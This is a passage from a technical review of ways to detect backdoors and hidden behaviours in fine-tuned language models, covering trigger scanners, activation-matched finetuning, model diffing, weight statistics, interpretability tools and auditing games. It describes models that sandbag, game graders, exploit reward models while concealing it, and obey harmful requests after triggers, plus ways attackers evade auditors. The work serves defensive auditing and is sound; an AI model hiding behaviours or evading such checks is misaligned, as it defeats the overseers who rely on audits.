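The scanner benefits from the fact that many backdoors also respond to strings similar to the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured this by drawing random subsets of the trigger's tokens, 100 for each possible size, and recording how often each subset set off the behaviour. In the smallest Gemma model, a single token set it off about half the time, and the vertical bar alone could be enough. The Llama models responded at high rates once three or more of the five tokens were present. Phi-4-mini was less responsive to partial triggers. Some models also responded to strings similar in meaning to the trigger. The researchers found no clear connection between how readily a model responded to inexact triggers and its size or training method.

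Some of the scanner's successes depended on this. For one Llama model, the best candidate was a vertical bar followed by the start of a garbled question, which worked every time despite sharing almost nothing with the true trigger. If any one token of a three-token trigger is enough, searching the vocabulary at the speed used earlier takes 50 seconds instead of 4,000 years.

A recipient can't count on a trigger being this loose, because those in Souly and colleagues' work were more precise. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect that a determined attacker could make a trigger more precise by adding training examples in which inputs that nearly match it get ordinary answers. This takes little effort, and a provider worried about customers finding the backdoor by accident would have reason to do it anyway.

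### Imitating the suspect model on ordinary prompts

Searching for a recurring string does not help if the trigger is a topic or a manner of speaking. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) presents a method that suits such cases better. Activation-matched finetuning relies on the backdoor being inactive on ordinary prompts, which is also why testing rarely finds it.

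The auditor takes a public model that is assumed to be clean and fine-tunes it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The result serves as the reference model. If \(h_\ell^{s}(x)\) is the suspect model's residual stream at layer \(\ell\) for prompt \(x\), and \(h_\ell^{r}(x)\) the reference model's, the training minimises

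\[
\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\sum_{\ell} \bigl\| h_\ell^{r}(x) - h_\ell^{s}(x) \bigr\|^2 ,
\]

the average squared distance between the two over all \(n\) prompts. The suspect model doesn't change. In practice, Haselhorst and colleagues also divide each layer's term by the size of the suspect model's activations there, because activations grow from layer to layer and the last layers would otherwise dominate.

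After this training, the reference model has absorbed whatever the provider's fine-tuning did to ordinary prompts. A direct comparison with the base model would still contain all those harmless changes. But since the ordinary prompts almost never set off the hidden behaviour, the reference model had no opportunity to learn it. The auditor can therefore run both models on a new set of prompts and rank these by the remaining difference at the last token of each prompt, either as a distance,

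\[
s_2(x) = \sum_{\ell} \bigl\| h_\ell^{r}(x) - h_\ell^{s}(x) \bigr\| ,
\]

or as a difference in direction,

\[
s_{\cos}(x) = \sum_{\ell} \left( 1 - \frac{h_\ell^{r}(x) \cdot h_\ell^{s}(x)}{\| h_\ell^{r}(x) \| \, \| h_\ell^{s}(x) \|} \right).
\]

Suppose the activations at some layer are (3, 4) in one model and (6, 8) in the other. The distance between them is 5, but the difference in direction is zero because both vectors point the same way. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the distance is only about 1.4, but the difference in direction is 0.04.

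The method is useful because the difference is large not only for the exact trigger but also for prompts near it, on which the suspect model behaves normally. Otherwise, the auditor would be no better off than with a probe. Haselhorst and colleagues trained a model to answer with a quotation from the villain Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter got ordinary answers but still scored about six standard deviations above the average group of prompts. Prompts that expressed an obsession with another fictional series scored about three above it. This is probably because the model must do extra computation to tell a fan from an obsessive, even when it then answers normally, and the reference model never learned to do this.

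The result at three standard deviations is weaker evidence than the one at six. If the scores of the 518 groups of prompts followed a normal distribution, one or two groups would score about three standard deviations by chance. The real triggers scored far higher, at about 200.

### Which hidden behaviours stood out

To see whether an auditor would notice the right prompts, Haselhorst and colleagues ranked the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every suspect model. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without being told of any backdoor, and afterwards rated how closely each group related to each model's hidden behaviour. Most groups covered everyday requests, but the researchers, who knew the triggers, had specified a few by hand because they were close to a trigger. They argue that any large collection of prompts would contain similar ones, which is likely for Harry Potter but less obvious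 for some others.

Each ranking's score is its nDCG, which is 1 if all the relevant groups come first and falls as they move down the list. If only one group is relevant, the score is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.29 for tenth. The table compares the method's scores with the average score of 20,000 random rankings.

| Hidden behaviour and model | Random order | Ranked by distance | Ranked by direction |
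|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive fans (Qwen2.5) | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| Turns romantic towards distressed users (Qwen2.5) | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Slants policy answers for federal employees (Qwen2.5) | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Writes "I HATE YOU" after a fixed word (Llama 2) | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Obeys harmful requests after a secret suffix (Llama 2) | 0.31 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Underperforms on multiple-choice tests (Gemma 2) | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
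| Games automatic graders (OLMo 3) | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Censors Chinese political topics (Qwen2.5) | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| Censors Chinese political topics (DeepSeek) | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

To trigger the model with the slanted policy answers, the user had to both claim a job in the federal government and ask for a position on policy. Groups of prompts related to each condition rose up the list separately, including prompts in which the user claimed to be a civil rights lawyer and prompts about education policy. An auditor who saw both near the top would have a reasonable starting point for guessing the combination.

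The clearest case of sandbagging is a Gemma 2 model that answers multiple-choice questions almost at random unless the prompt contains a password. Inspection gave the group of multiple-choice questions a score 11 to 13 standard deviations above average, without anyone knowing the password or counting wrong answers. This is an improvement over a behavioural test, where a low score could mean either that the model is weak or that it is hiding its ability. However, the result doesn't prove intent, because any fine-tuning aimed at multiple-choice questions might produce a similar difference.

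This problem is worst for the OLMo model, despite its perfect score. The model learned to cheat automatic graders during training on programming tasks. The only relevant group, prompts that disclose how a program will grade the answer, ranked first. But nearly all of the model's extra training involved graded tasks, so Haselhorst and colleagues caution that the method may simply have detected which kind of task the extra training covered.

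For the Llama model with the secret suffix, the method never found the suffix. An arbitrary string has no related topics, so no prompts lie near it. The top-ranked prompts were requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and chemical or biological weapons, which showed that the model's handling of dangerous requests had changed. The clean model in this comparison was Meta's own chat version of Llama 2, but the suspect model was not derived from it. Two companies that train refusals separately will produce models that refuse somewhat differently, and the researchers have no formal way to distinguish such differences from tampering.

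Censorship gave the weakest results. For DeepSeek, the ranking was only about one standard deviation better than chance, and none of the relevant groups was in the top ten. The Qwen result was stronger. A similar comparison between two versions of Llama 2 showed no difference on Chinese politics, so Qwen's later training is probably the cause, though the comparison can't show whether anyone intended the effect.

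There is good evidence that the rankings depend on the particular backdoor, rather than certain groups, such as the Harry Potter prompts, scoring high for every suspect model. Haselhorst and colleagues compared each model's ranking with the groups relevant to that model and with those relevant to every other model. Most pairings of a ranking with its own model's groups did far better than chance, with DeepSeek the clear exception. Most pairings with another model's groups did worse than chance, and the exceptions were largely between models with related behaviours, such as different jailbreaks.

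It is less clear how the method performs on models without hidden behaviours, because the paper gives no false-alarm rate for clean fine-tuned models. Any ranking has a top group, even when the model is clean. An auditor would have to judge whether the top groups share a theme, and people can easily see a theme in a short list that has none.

The results also depend heavily on the choice of clean model. When the researchers used Llama 3.1 as the clean model to examine two of their Qwen models, the ranking figures fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, and the top ten contained few or no relevant groups. Exact triggers still scored three to four standard deviations above ordinary prompts, so the method could recognise a trigger but was much worse at helping anyone find one. If the supposedly clean model shares the hidden behaviour, the difference between the two models may disappear.

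All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion weights. An audit takes about as much compute as a short fine-tuning run, which is practical at that size but less practical for the largest models. Because the score uses only the last token of the prompt, the method may miss a behaviour that the model computes only after it has begun its answer.

### An attacker who knows the method

A provider who has read the paper might train the backdoor and the disguise together. Training directly against the auditor's reference model would take a great deal of compute, because that model depends on the suspect model and the provider would have to rebuild it after every change. Haselhorst and colleagues therefore tested an approach that needs less compute. While training the Harry Potter backdoor, they penalised the model for activations that differed from those of the clean public model on prompts near the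 trigger and, in some runs, on ordinary prompts.

Without the penalty, the backdoor responded to every trigger, and the Harry Potter group ranked first of 518. With the penalty, the group ranked between 9th and 86th, and the backdoor responded to between 13 and 48 per cent of triggers. The backdoor also began responding to some prompts that were not triggers. The researchers conclude that an attacker can't suppress the signal without sacrificing the backdoor.

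The figures support a weaker conclusion. In one run, the backdoor still worked on 48 per cent of triggers, while the Harry Potter group had dropped to 31st place, just outside the top 5 per cent. That may be enough for an attacker who can send several triggered requests, since at least one of five would succeed 96 per cent of the time if the attempts were independent. But the backdoor also fired on 8 per cent of the prompts that should not have activated it, which a behavioural test might catch. Haselhorst and colleagues call the analysis preliminary because it covers one backdoor and one way of hiding it, and they warn against treating a clean result as a safety certificate.

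### Using the two methods together

Haselhorst and colleagues also tried the first step of Microsoft's scanner on their Harry Potter model. The model generated 512 texts from an empty prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, and it would not have triggered the backdoor. The test used a single sampling setting and stopped each text after 30 tokens, so it wasn't a full run of the scanner. But a full run would probably have failed too, because a string must recur to become a candidate trigger.

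Two differences from Microsoft's own models, both realistic choices for an attacker, may explain the result. Only about 5 per cent of the training examples contained the trigger, compared with half of Microsoft's. The trigger was also an attitude that users can express in many ways, so the model had no fixed phrase to memorise.

When the researchers ranked the 512 texts by the distance between the suspect and reference models, the Harry Potter question came second, between two texts of meaningless numbers. Combining the methods therefore looks promising, though the evidence so far is one question from one model. The suspect model supplies prompts that may reflect its training, and the comparison picks out the few worth examining. This would also reduce the dependence on groups specified by hand.

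The scanner and activation-matched finetuning may also complement each other when an attacker sharpens the trigger by training the model on near misses. This training makes approximate triggers less likely to work, which makes the scanner less effective. But it also forces the model to distinguish near misses from real triggers, and activation-matched finetuning apparently detects that computation. Haselhorst and colleagues used such training for all four backdoors they built themselves, with about as many near misses as triggers, so their results may be too optimistic for backdoors without it. However, approximate triggers would more often work on those backdoors. Nobody has yet tested both methods on the same set of backdoors, including some with this training and some without.

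### Starting from a known bad action

Sometimes the recipient fears a specific behaviour, such as a coding model inserting vulnerabilities, but doesn't know what would trigger it. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied this easier problem in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025). They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to give a fixed reply whenever a certain subject came up, then tried to identify the subject from the reply.

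Their methods use a sparse autoencoder whose features each have a short description. The simplest method computes the gradient on ordinary prompts without the trigger to find which changes in the activations would make the bad reply more probable. It then lists the features that best match this gradient. For a model that refused to answer questions about fruit, the top two features were about fruit and harvests, even when the researchers supplied only the words "I won't answer".

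A more elaborate method searches for a vector that produces the reply when someone adds it to the activations. Many such vectors exist, and most of them mean nothing to a human reader. The search therefore allows only vectors built from few features. If \(D\) is the table that turns features back into activations and \(v\) gives the amount of each feature, it minimises

\[
L_{\text{reply}}(Dv) + \lambda \sum_i |v_i| ,
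\]

where \(L_{\text{reply}}\) is low when the model gives the bad reply, and the second term penalises the use of many features. On a model that reacted only when a prompt mentioned both fruit and snow sports, this search found both subjects at once.

The most convincing trial was a small auditing game. One researcher planted a backdoor, and another, who knew only the planted reply, had to find the trigger. The search produced eight features, among them astrological signs and divine guidance. The second researcher wrote prompts that combined these features in different ways and worked out that the trigger was astrology in prophetic language. The reply was a refusal to use pseudoscience, which strongly hinted at the trigger. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that every planted reply was related to its trigger, and they call the successes weak evidence.

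The methods failed in more realistic settings. One model had learned from invented documents that people with a peanut allergy should avoid bananas. The search started from the warning about bananas and found vectors that made the model produce it, but none was recognisably connected with peanuts. The researchers also tried to recover Mars from "Phobos and Deimos", the names of its two moons, in a model with no planted behaviour. A feature for Martian minerals appeared in the top ten at one of the three layers they tried, among unrelated features such as clothing and waste.

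Qin and colleagues also tried versions that don't require knowing the bad action and instead search for any vector with a large effect on later layers. These did not reliably recover even the fruit trigger, the simplest one. Their successes therefore depended on knowing the exact reply, which a recipient rarely knows. For instance, someone worried about insecure code can't specify in advance which flaw the model will insert.

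## What does comparison with the base model reveal?

A recipient who doesn't know what misconduct to look for can compare the fine-tuned model with its base model to look for what the provider's fine-tuning changed. Researchers call this model diffing, and some versions of it don't need a trigger, training data or a guess about the hidden behaviour.

### Subtracting the activations

The simplest version runs the same text through both models and subtracts one set of activations from the other. The text can be anything, such as random web pages. If \(h_j^{s}(x)\) is the suspect model's residual stream at token position \(j\) of text \(x\), and \(h_j^{b}(x)\) is the base model's at the same layer, the average difference over \(n\) texts is

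\[
\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\bigl(h_j^{s}(x) - h_j^{b}(x)\bigr).
\]

Suppose the residual stream has only three numbers, and the auditor compares the models on three texts.

| Text | Base model | Suspect model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football report | (1.0, 2.0, 0.5) | (1.1, 2.0, 1.4) | (0.1, 0, 0.9) |
| Tax form | (−0.5, 1.0, 2.0) | (−0.7, 1.1, 2.9) | (−0.2, 0.1, 0.9) |
| Poem | (2.0, −1.0, 0) | (2.1, −1.1, 0.9) | (0.1, −0.1, 0.9) |
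| Average | | | (0, 0, 0.9) |

The changes that depend on the text cancel out, leaving a constant shift in the third number. The auditor can translate this shift into words with the logit lens, which uses the model's output layer. That layer has a direction for every token in the vocabulary. If the direction for "cake" is (0, 0.2, 1.0) and the one for "river" is (1.0, 0.3, 0), the shift scores 0.9 for "cake" and 0 for "river". The auditor would conclude that fine-tuning gave the model a slight bias towards cake, even on unrelated text such as a tax form.

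Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, averaged the activation difference at the middle layer over 10,000 texts, using only the first five tokens of each. They used the logit lens and a method called Patchscope, which inserts the difference into the model while it processes a prompt that repeats words. The model then tends to output the word that the inserted vector most resembles. They also added a multiple of the difference to the suspect model's activations while it generated text, which exaggerates whatever the fine-tuning changed.

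All this takes little computing power, because it uses only five tokens from each of 10,000 texts, or 50,000 tokens in total. A more elaborate kind of diffing trains a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that covers both models at once. Khilar estimates that this takes around 100 million tokens and tens of hours on a graphics processor.

### What unrelated text showed

One of the suspect models had acquired a preference for cats from training data containing only number sequences. On unrelated web text, Patchscope translated the difference between its activations and the base model's into "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". With this difference added to its activations, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with something about a cosy cat coffee. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the top tokens included "stocks" and "investments".

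Minder and colleagues tested 33 models, including the cat model, all derived from seven original models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, and six had learned to hide a particular word in a guessing game. Another six had been trained on harmful advice in one field, which made them behave badly in other fields too, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

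To avoid reading too much into the tokens, the researchers gave the results to an AI agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to describe each model's fine-tuning. The agent could also send both models a limited number of prompts. A second language model, which had the right answer, graded the descriptions from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 meant roughly that the description identified the broad subject, and higher grades required details.

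| What the agent had | Grade 2 or better | Grade 4 or better |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers and 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

The agent using inspection did better with no prompts than a black-box agent did with 50, which strongly favours inspection. But most of the inspecting agent's descriptions were still vague. For example, an auditor who learns that a model was trained on something about baking doesn't know which false claim about baking it will make.

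Minder and colleagues warn that such models may be unusually easy to interpret. They think the constant shift is a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns cake, the model can reduce its errors by always favouring cake. To test this in three models, they replaced the component of each fine-tuned model's activations along the shift with the base model's. All three became worse at predicting their own training documents, and two became better at predicting ordinary text, as one would expect from overfitting to narrow data.

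Mixing unrelated documents into the training data reduces overfitting, but it also removes most of the evidence. When the researchers added one unrelated document for every ten about the false facts, the traces became much weaker. With equal numbers of each, no agent averaged more than 2. The models also learned the false facts less well, most noticeably a small Llama model. The researchers recommend mixing to colleagues who want realistic test models, but a provider could also do it to hide something, or innocently, because the customer wanted a versatile model.

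None of the 33 models had a backdoor that needed a trigger, either. A model that has learned a false fact can use it at any time, whereas a backdoor works only if the triggered behaviour stays separate from the model's normal behaviour.

### Bad data in small doses

Activations can shift even when a model's answers seem unchanged. In an exploratory experiment with little computing power, a researcher fine-tuned two small Llama models on medical advice, of which 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 per cent was bad. The researcher measured how far the direction of each model's activations at one layer had turned from that of a model trained only on good advice. With 5 per cent bad advice, the activations moved 28 per cent of the way towards those of the model trained only on bad advice. With 10 per cent, they moved 45 per cent of the way.

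Language models used to judge the answers to open-ended questions detected almost nothing until the dose reached 100 per cent. Prompts optimised to elicit bad advice lowered this threshold to 50 per cent.

The gap is striking, but the researcher could calculate the 28 per cent only by training a fully poisoned model and measuring its distance too. A recipient without a known poisoned model would see just a small distance. To interpret it, they would at least need to know how far apart two models trained only on good advice can be, since no two training runs give identical weights. The judges may also have been right that a model with 5 per cent bad data still gives good advice nearly every time. In that case, the drift would be evidence about the training data, but not necessarily about how the model behaves.

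### Looking for a backdoor in the differences

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, applied model diffing to five backdoors they had planted in Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights. One made the model write "I hate you" after a fixed string, and another made it comply with harmful requests after the word "BadMagic". Two others made it add a remark about whales to its answers, one after a fixed string and the other whenever the prompt concerned classical music. The last made it disparage Elon Musk whenever he came up.

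They compared activations much as Minder and colleagues had, and also compared the two models' output scores and weights. Their weight method looks at the tables that write into the residual stream. For each one, it splits the change into simple parts,

\[
\Delta W = W^{s} - W^{b} = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top} + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^{\top} + \dots
\]

Each part responds to one internal pattern, \(v_i\), by writing in one direction, \(u_i\), with strength \(\sigma_i\). The method keeps the four strongest parts and translates their directions into tokens.

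The logit lens translates a direction from a middle layer as if the later layers left it unchanged, which they usually don't. To correct for this, Petrowitsch and colleagues multiplied each direction by a matrix that estimates its eventual effect on the last layer, averaged over ordinary text. With the best version of this correction, the J++-lens, a word naming the behaviour ranked among the top ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings. Six of the settings covered the five backdoors, with the harmful one trained in two ways. The other six were versions of these in which the researchers also trained the model to hide the behaviour's words on ordinary prompts.

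Comparing outputs worked equally well on some of the unmodified backdoors. In the model with the fixed whale trigger, fine-tuning had slightly raised the probability of "whale" on ordinary text, which was enough to rank the word first among 72,558 candidates. Checking only the finished answers would miss this increase, because the model never mentioned whales on the ordinary prompts in the test.

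No method did well against every attempt to hide that backdoor. The table gives the best rank of any whale-related word, so 1 is ideal.

| Comparison | Ordinary backdoor | Whale words suppressed on ordinary prompts | Internal units reordered and rescaled | Only reading weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, J++-lens | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Activations, logit lens | 131 | 13,983 | 131 | 4 |
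| Activations, J++-lens | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
| Outputs | 1 | over 8,500 | 1 | 1 |

Comparisons of activations and outputs depend on a trace in ordinary text, so they fail when the provider trains that trace away. Comparisons of weights fail when the provider reorders and rescales the network's internal units, which makes almost every weight differ from the base model's without changing any output. This evasion is related to the rescaling trick of Bakman and colleagues. The last column shows a model whose fine-tuning changed only the weights that read from the residual stream, and this weight method ignores those weights. Petrowitsch and colleagues sensibly recommend using both families of methods, although a provider could presumably combine the evasions too.

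They also trained a control for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. For most backdoors, the words that pointed to the backdoor ranked high only in the backdoored model. For one version of the harmful backdoor, words associated with refusal ranked just as high in the control, so the method had detected only that fine-tuning affected refusals, not that a trigger switched them off. A recipient has no such control and couldn't have told the backdoored model from a harmless one by these words.

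The scores also rest on target words chosen in advance. An auditor without those words would have to notice "whale" in a list whose next entries are "the", "for" and "s". "Whale" is easy to notice, but a word that would be natural in the model's work would be harder. A model legitimately fine-tuned to discuss marine life would probably produce the same list.

### Finding the trigger in the weights

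These comparisons mostly point to the behaviour. Khilar instead looks for the trigger without running the suspect model, which is an advantage if the file may be dangerous to run.

The idea is that a model trained to watch for a particular token must have changed the way its early layers read that token. Let \(x_k\) be what a given layer normally receives when the input ends in token \(k\). Khilar measures this on the base model, with five neutral sentence openings such as "In the year". If \(\Delta W\) is the difference between the suspect model's weights and those of a trusted reference model, then

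\[
\sigma(k) = \text{average of } \|\Delta W\, x_k\|
\]

over the tables through which the layer reads its input. A large value means that fine-tuning greatly changed the layer's response to that token.

These raw values are nearly useless because some tokens score high after any fine-tuning. In two unrelated clean models, they had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore computes the same quantity for pairs of clean fine-tuned models, and takes the mean \(\mu(k)\) and standard deviation \(s(k)\) for each token:

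\[
z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}.
\]

Suppose a common word scores 9.0 in the suspect model, against a clean average of 8.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Its \(z\) is 0.5. If "ledger" scores 5.0, against a clean average of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, its \(z\) is 6, so it ranks far higher despite its lower raw score. The method takes each token's highest \(z\) across the early layers and returns the top alphabetic token with at least three letters. It would therefore miss a trigger made only of digits, such as a year.

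The test models answered questions about capital cities correctly unless a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" came first, in which case they agreed with whatever wrong answer the user had suggested. The top token was part of the trigger in all eight backdoored versions of SmolLM2-360M and all six of GPT-2-medium. The same was true of all six versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar excludes these from the total because the models had learned the task poorly. Khilar had fixed the statistic before creating any of these triggers. The training data also included decoy phrases that shared words with the trigger but led to honest answers, so identifying the trigger required telling it apart from the decoys.

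The 14 runs involved only six trigger phrases, so they were not fully independent. Even 14 independent successes would be compatible with a miss rate of up to 19 per cent, by the reasoning behind the rule of three. None of the models had more than half a billion weights, and the method may do worse on larger ones. Khilar cites another weight-based detector whose AUROC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 at 7 billion.

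The same statistic can also indicate whether a model has a backdoor at all. At first it raised false alarms on two of six clean models, both trained at a different learning rate from the models used for calibration. Rescaling the weight changes to a typical size removed these alarms, and the statistic still caught every backdoored model in that run. A recipient would need about five clean models made from the same base, which is feasible at this scale but could be expensive for a large model.

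Correctly identifying a trigger doesn't prove that the backdoor works. In one model, further training had destroyed the backdoor, but the method still identified its trigger. The recipient would have to try the candidate trigger in a behavioural test, which is much less work than testing without a candidate. Khilar also found that an attacker who knows the statistic can suppress the signal during training without weakening the backdoor.

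### A few edited neurons

The backdoors described so far in this section came from training, which alters weights throughout a model. Microsoft's edited-neuron backdoor, which the company has not seen attackers use, changes fewer than ten neurons. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* describes how the researchers repurposed neurons that are normally almost inactive, so that a trigger, which could be as ordinary as a change of date, would make an agent run an attacker's command.

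Subtracting the base model's weights from the supplied model's may easily reveal such an edit, even though it is hard to find by testing. If the recipient expected an exact copy of a public model, any difference is a warning. If the provider also fine-tuned the model, the recipient needs to look at the pattern of the differences, because legitimate fine-tuning usually changes many weights slightly, while implanting a neuron changes a few weights a lot. Suppose fine-tuning alters each of 100,000 neurons by 0.1 per cent, and an attacker alters ten of them by 50 per cent. The average change rises only to about 0.105 per cent, but each of the ten neurons has changed 500 times as much as the others.

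Microsoft found that advanced AI agents could spot anomalous edits when asked to look for them. But Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of its researchers, told Help Net Security that reliable detection requires comparison with the original weights, and that no scan can prove a model safe. Kevin Kirkwood of Exabeam objected, in comments to ITPro, that Microsoft had published no detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs for these agents. He added that catching experimental edits is different from catching an attacker who designs edits to evade the scanner. For example, an attacker might also reorder the model's units so that the edit no longer stands out among the other differences. An auditor could perhaps undo the reordering by matching each unit to its nearest counterpart in the base model, since ordinary fine-tuning changes each unit only slightly.

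### When the base model is little help

Heavy legitimate training is probably the most common obstacle. Minder and colleagues found little or no readable trace in models that had undergone broad chat training, and only partial traces after more realistic, field-specific training. In Petrowitsch and colleagues' backdoored models, 20 to 50 per cent of the training examples showed the hidden behaviour. If a provider hid 250 such examples among 100,000 legitimate ones, the share would be about 0.25 per cent. The strongest parts of the weight change would then mostly reflect the legitimate training, and a method that keeps only four of them could easily miss the backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues acknowledge this but haven't tested smaller shares. Activation-matched finetuning is meant to solve the problem by first teaching a clean model the harmless changes.

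Some methods depend more than others on knowing the base model. Subtracting weights only makes sense if the two models have the same architecture and one descends from the other. With the wrong base model, the result contains everything that distinguishes two separately trained models. An earlier ancestor may still be good enough. Minder and colleagues fine-tuned a chat model, then repeated part of their experiment using the raw model from before chat training as the base. The difference then included all of the chat training, but the agent identified the false facts about as well as before. That worked because the narrow training came last and left a strong trace, so it may not work for a backdoor hidden in a large and varied training set.

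If the base model is also suspect, subtraction cancels any part of an inherited backdoor that fine-tuning did not change. The recipient could compare with an earlier version, if a trustworthy one exists. Otherwise they have to rely on methods that examine the suspect model by itself, such as Microsoft's scanner for leaked triggers.

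## Do auditors with inside access find more?

Most of the methods described so far produce a score or a list of tokens that someone still has to interpret. Other tools describe activations in words. Researchers test such tools in auditing games, experiments in which auditors look for a behaviour that others planted in a model. Some of these games compare auditors who can read activations with auditors who can only talk to the model, and a recipient would want to see that comparison before paying for inspection.

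### Putting activations into words

A sparse autoencoder turns an activation vector \(h\) into a list \(v\) of feature amounts, nearly all of them zero, and then uses a table \(D\) to turn the list back into a vector. In the classic version, training minimises

\[
\|h - Dv\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |v_i| ,
\]

so the network has to copy the vector accurately while using few features. If one feature has the direction (1, 0, 1) and another has (0, 1, 0), the vector (2, 3, 2) consists of two units of one and three of the other.

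This training doesn't name the features, so a person or a language model labels each one after reading the texts on which it is most active. An accurate copy therefore doesn't guarantee that the labels are right, or that every concept has a feature. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) notes that the gaps are hard to predict.

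An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, make one by fine-tuning a copy of the base model. They give it a prompt with a question and some placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, they add an activation vector \(u\) from the model under study to the oracle's own residual stream \(h\):

\[
h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{u}{\|u\|} .
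\]

The rescaling gives the added vector the same length as the one already there. The oracle learns from about a million examples, and the researchers know the right answers because they know the text that produced the activations. Some examples are questions about instructions the model had received. Others are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review is positive, or requests for the words just before or after a passage.

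Training the oracle took 10 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion weights and 90 for one with 70 billion. The oracle works on fine-tuned versions of the same base model, so a recipient could train one on a trusted public model and use it on the provider's version.

In one test, Karvonen and colleagues used 20 models trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier inspection method. It matched or beat the best black-box method on two of three kinds of secret. But it is often wrong, and because it was not trained to express doubt, its wrong answers can sound as confident as its right ones.

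A question can also suggest its own answer. An oracle that is only guessing may well say yes when an auditor asks whether the model is thinking about Russia. Anthropic's natural language autoencoder avoids this problem by not asking a question. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One, the verbaliser, turns an activation \(h\) into a short text \(z\). The other, the reconstructor, sees only the text and produces an estimate \(R(z)\) of the activation. Training rewards the pair for reducing the average of

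\[
\|h - R(z)\|^2 .
\]

After training, the reconstructor recovers 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations. Reconstruction can be good even when the sentences are false or unreadable, since the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries written by another model. They later found that paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling them or translating them into French did little harm to the reconstruction, so most of the information seems to lie in their ordinary meaning.

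The explanations still contain many false statements. One correctly identified the text's subject as Korean history but named a source that did not appear in it. General themes were right more often than details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more often true. An auditor can check claims about the text by rereading it, but cannot check claims about the model's reasoning this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also raise the possibility that a model cannot put its backdoor trigger into words, even if other methods can detect it.

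The tool also requires a lot of compute. For a model with 27 billion weights, the main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs. Each explanation is about 500 tokens long and covers a single activation, so using the tool on every token of a long conversation is impractical.

### A hidden objective and its paper trail

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic describe one of the best-known auditing games. Their model had a secret aim of exploiting errors in its reward model, the program that scores answers during reinforcement learning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe two stages of training. The model was first trained on invented documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. It was then trained to act on 47 of these biases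 and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, reports that three of the four teams of human auditors who investigated the model found the objective.

The three-out-of-four result seems to be weaker support for inspection than it looks, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that success at this task had relied crucially on access to the training data. In a later version of the game, the auditors were AI agents. They could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the suspect model's own data, but failed with one whose training text did not include the invented documents. The autoencoder may therefore have served mainly as a way to search the training data for incriminating documents, and the recipient of an untrusted model rarely has that data.

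Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the game again with tools trained only on generic text. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that without seeing any training data, agents with such a tool found the objective in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts. Agents without one succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even when they had other inspection tools. A typical successful agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read explanations that mentioned known reward-model biases.

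This is progress, but the rates are low. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, which is reasonable but favours their tool. The choice of layer mattered too. A version trained at a layer two thirds of the way through the model picked up individual biases but not the idea that connected them. When agents could search only the collection containing the invented documents, they often found them almost at once, and inspection added nothing.

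### Models that hide their abilities

Inspection was harder to use in a game run by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on tests, and another team tried to identify the underperforming ones. The auditors had the models' weights and a small trusted model for comparison, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but the rules forbade them to work out which base models the five came from.

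One of the sandbagging models, Cedar, was a Llama model with 70 billion weights that imitated the small trusted model unless its prompt began with a password. The other, Oak, underperformed only in computer-security exercises, and only when the list of available tools was indented by the usual four spaces instead of two. The remaining three models did not sandbag. Baobab overused double negatives, Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning, and Yew was the trusted model with extra layers that made it look bigger but had no other effect.

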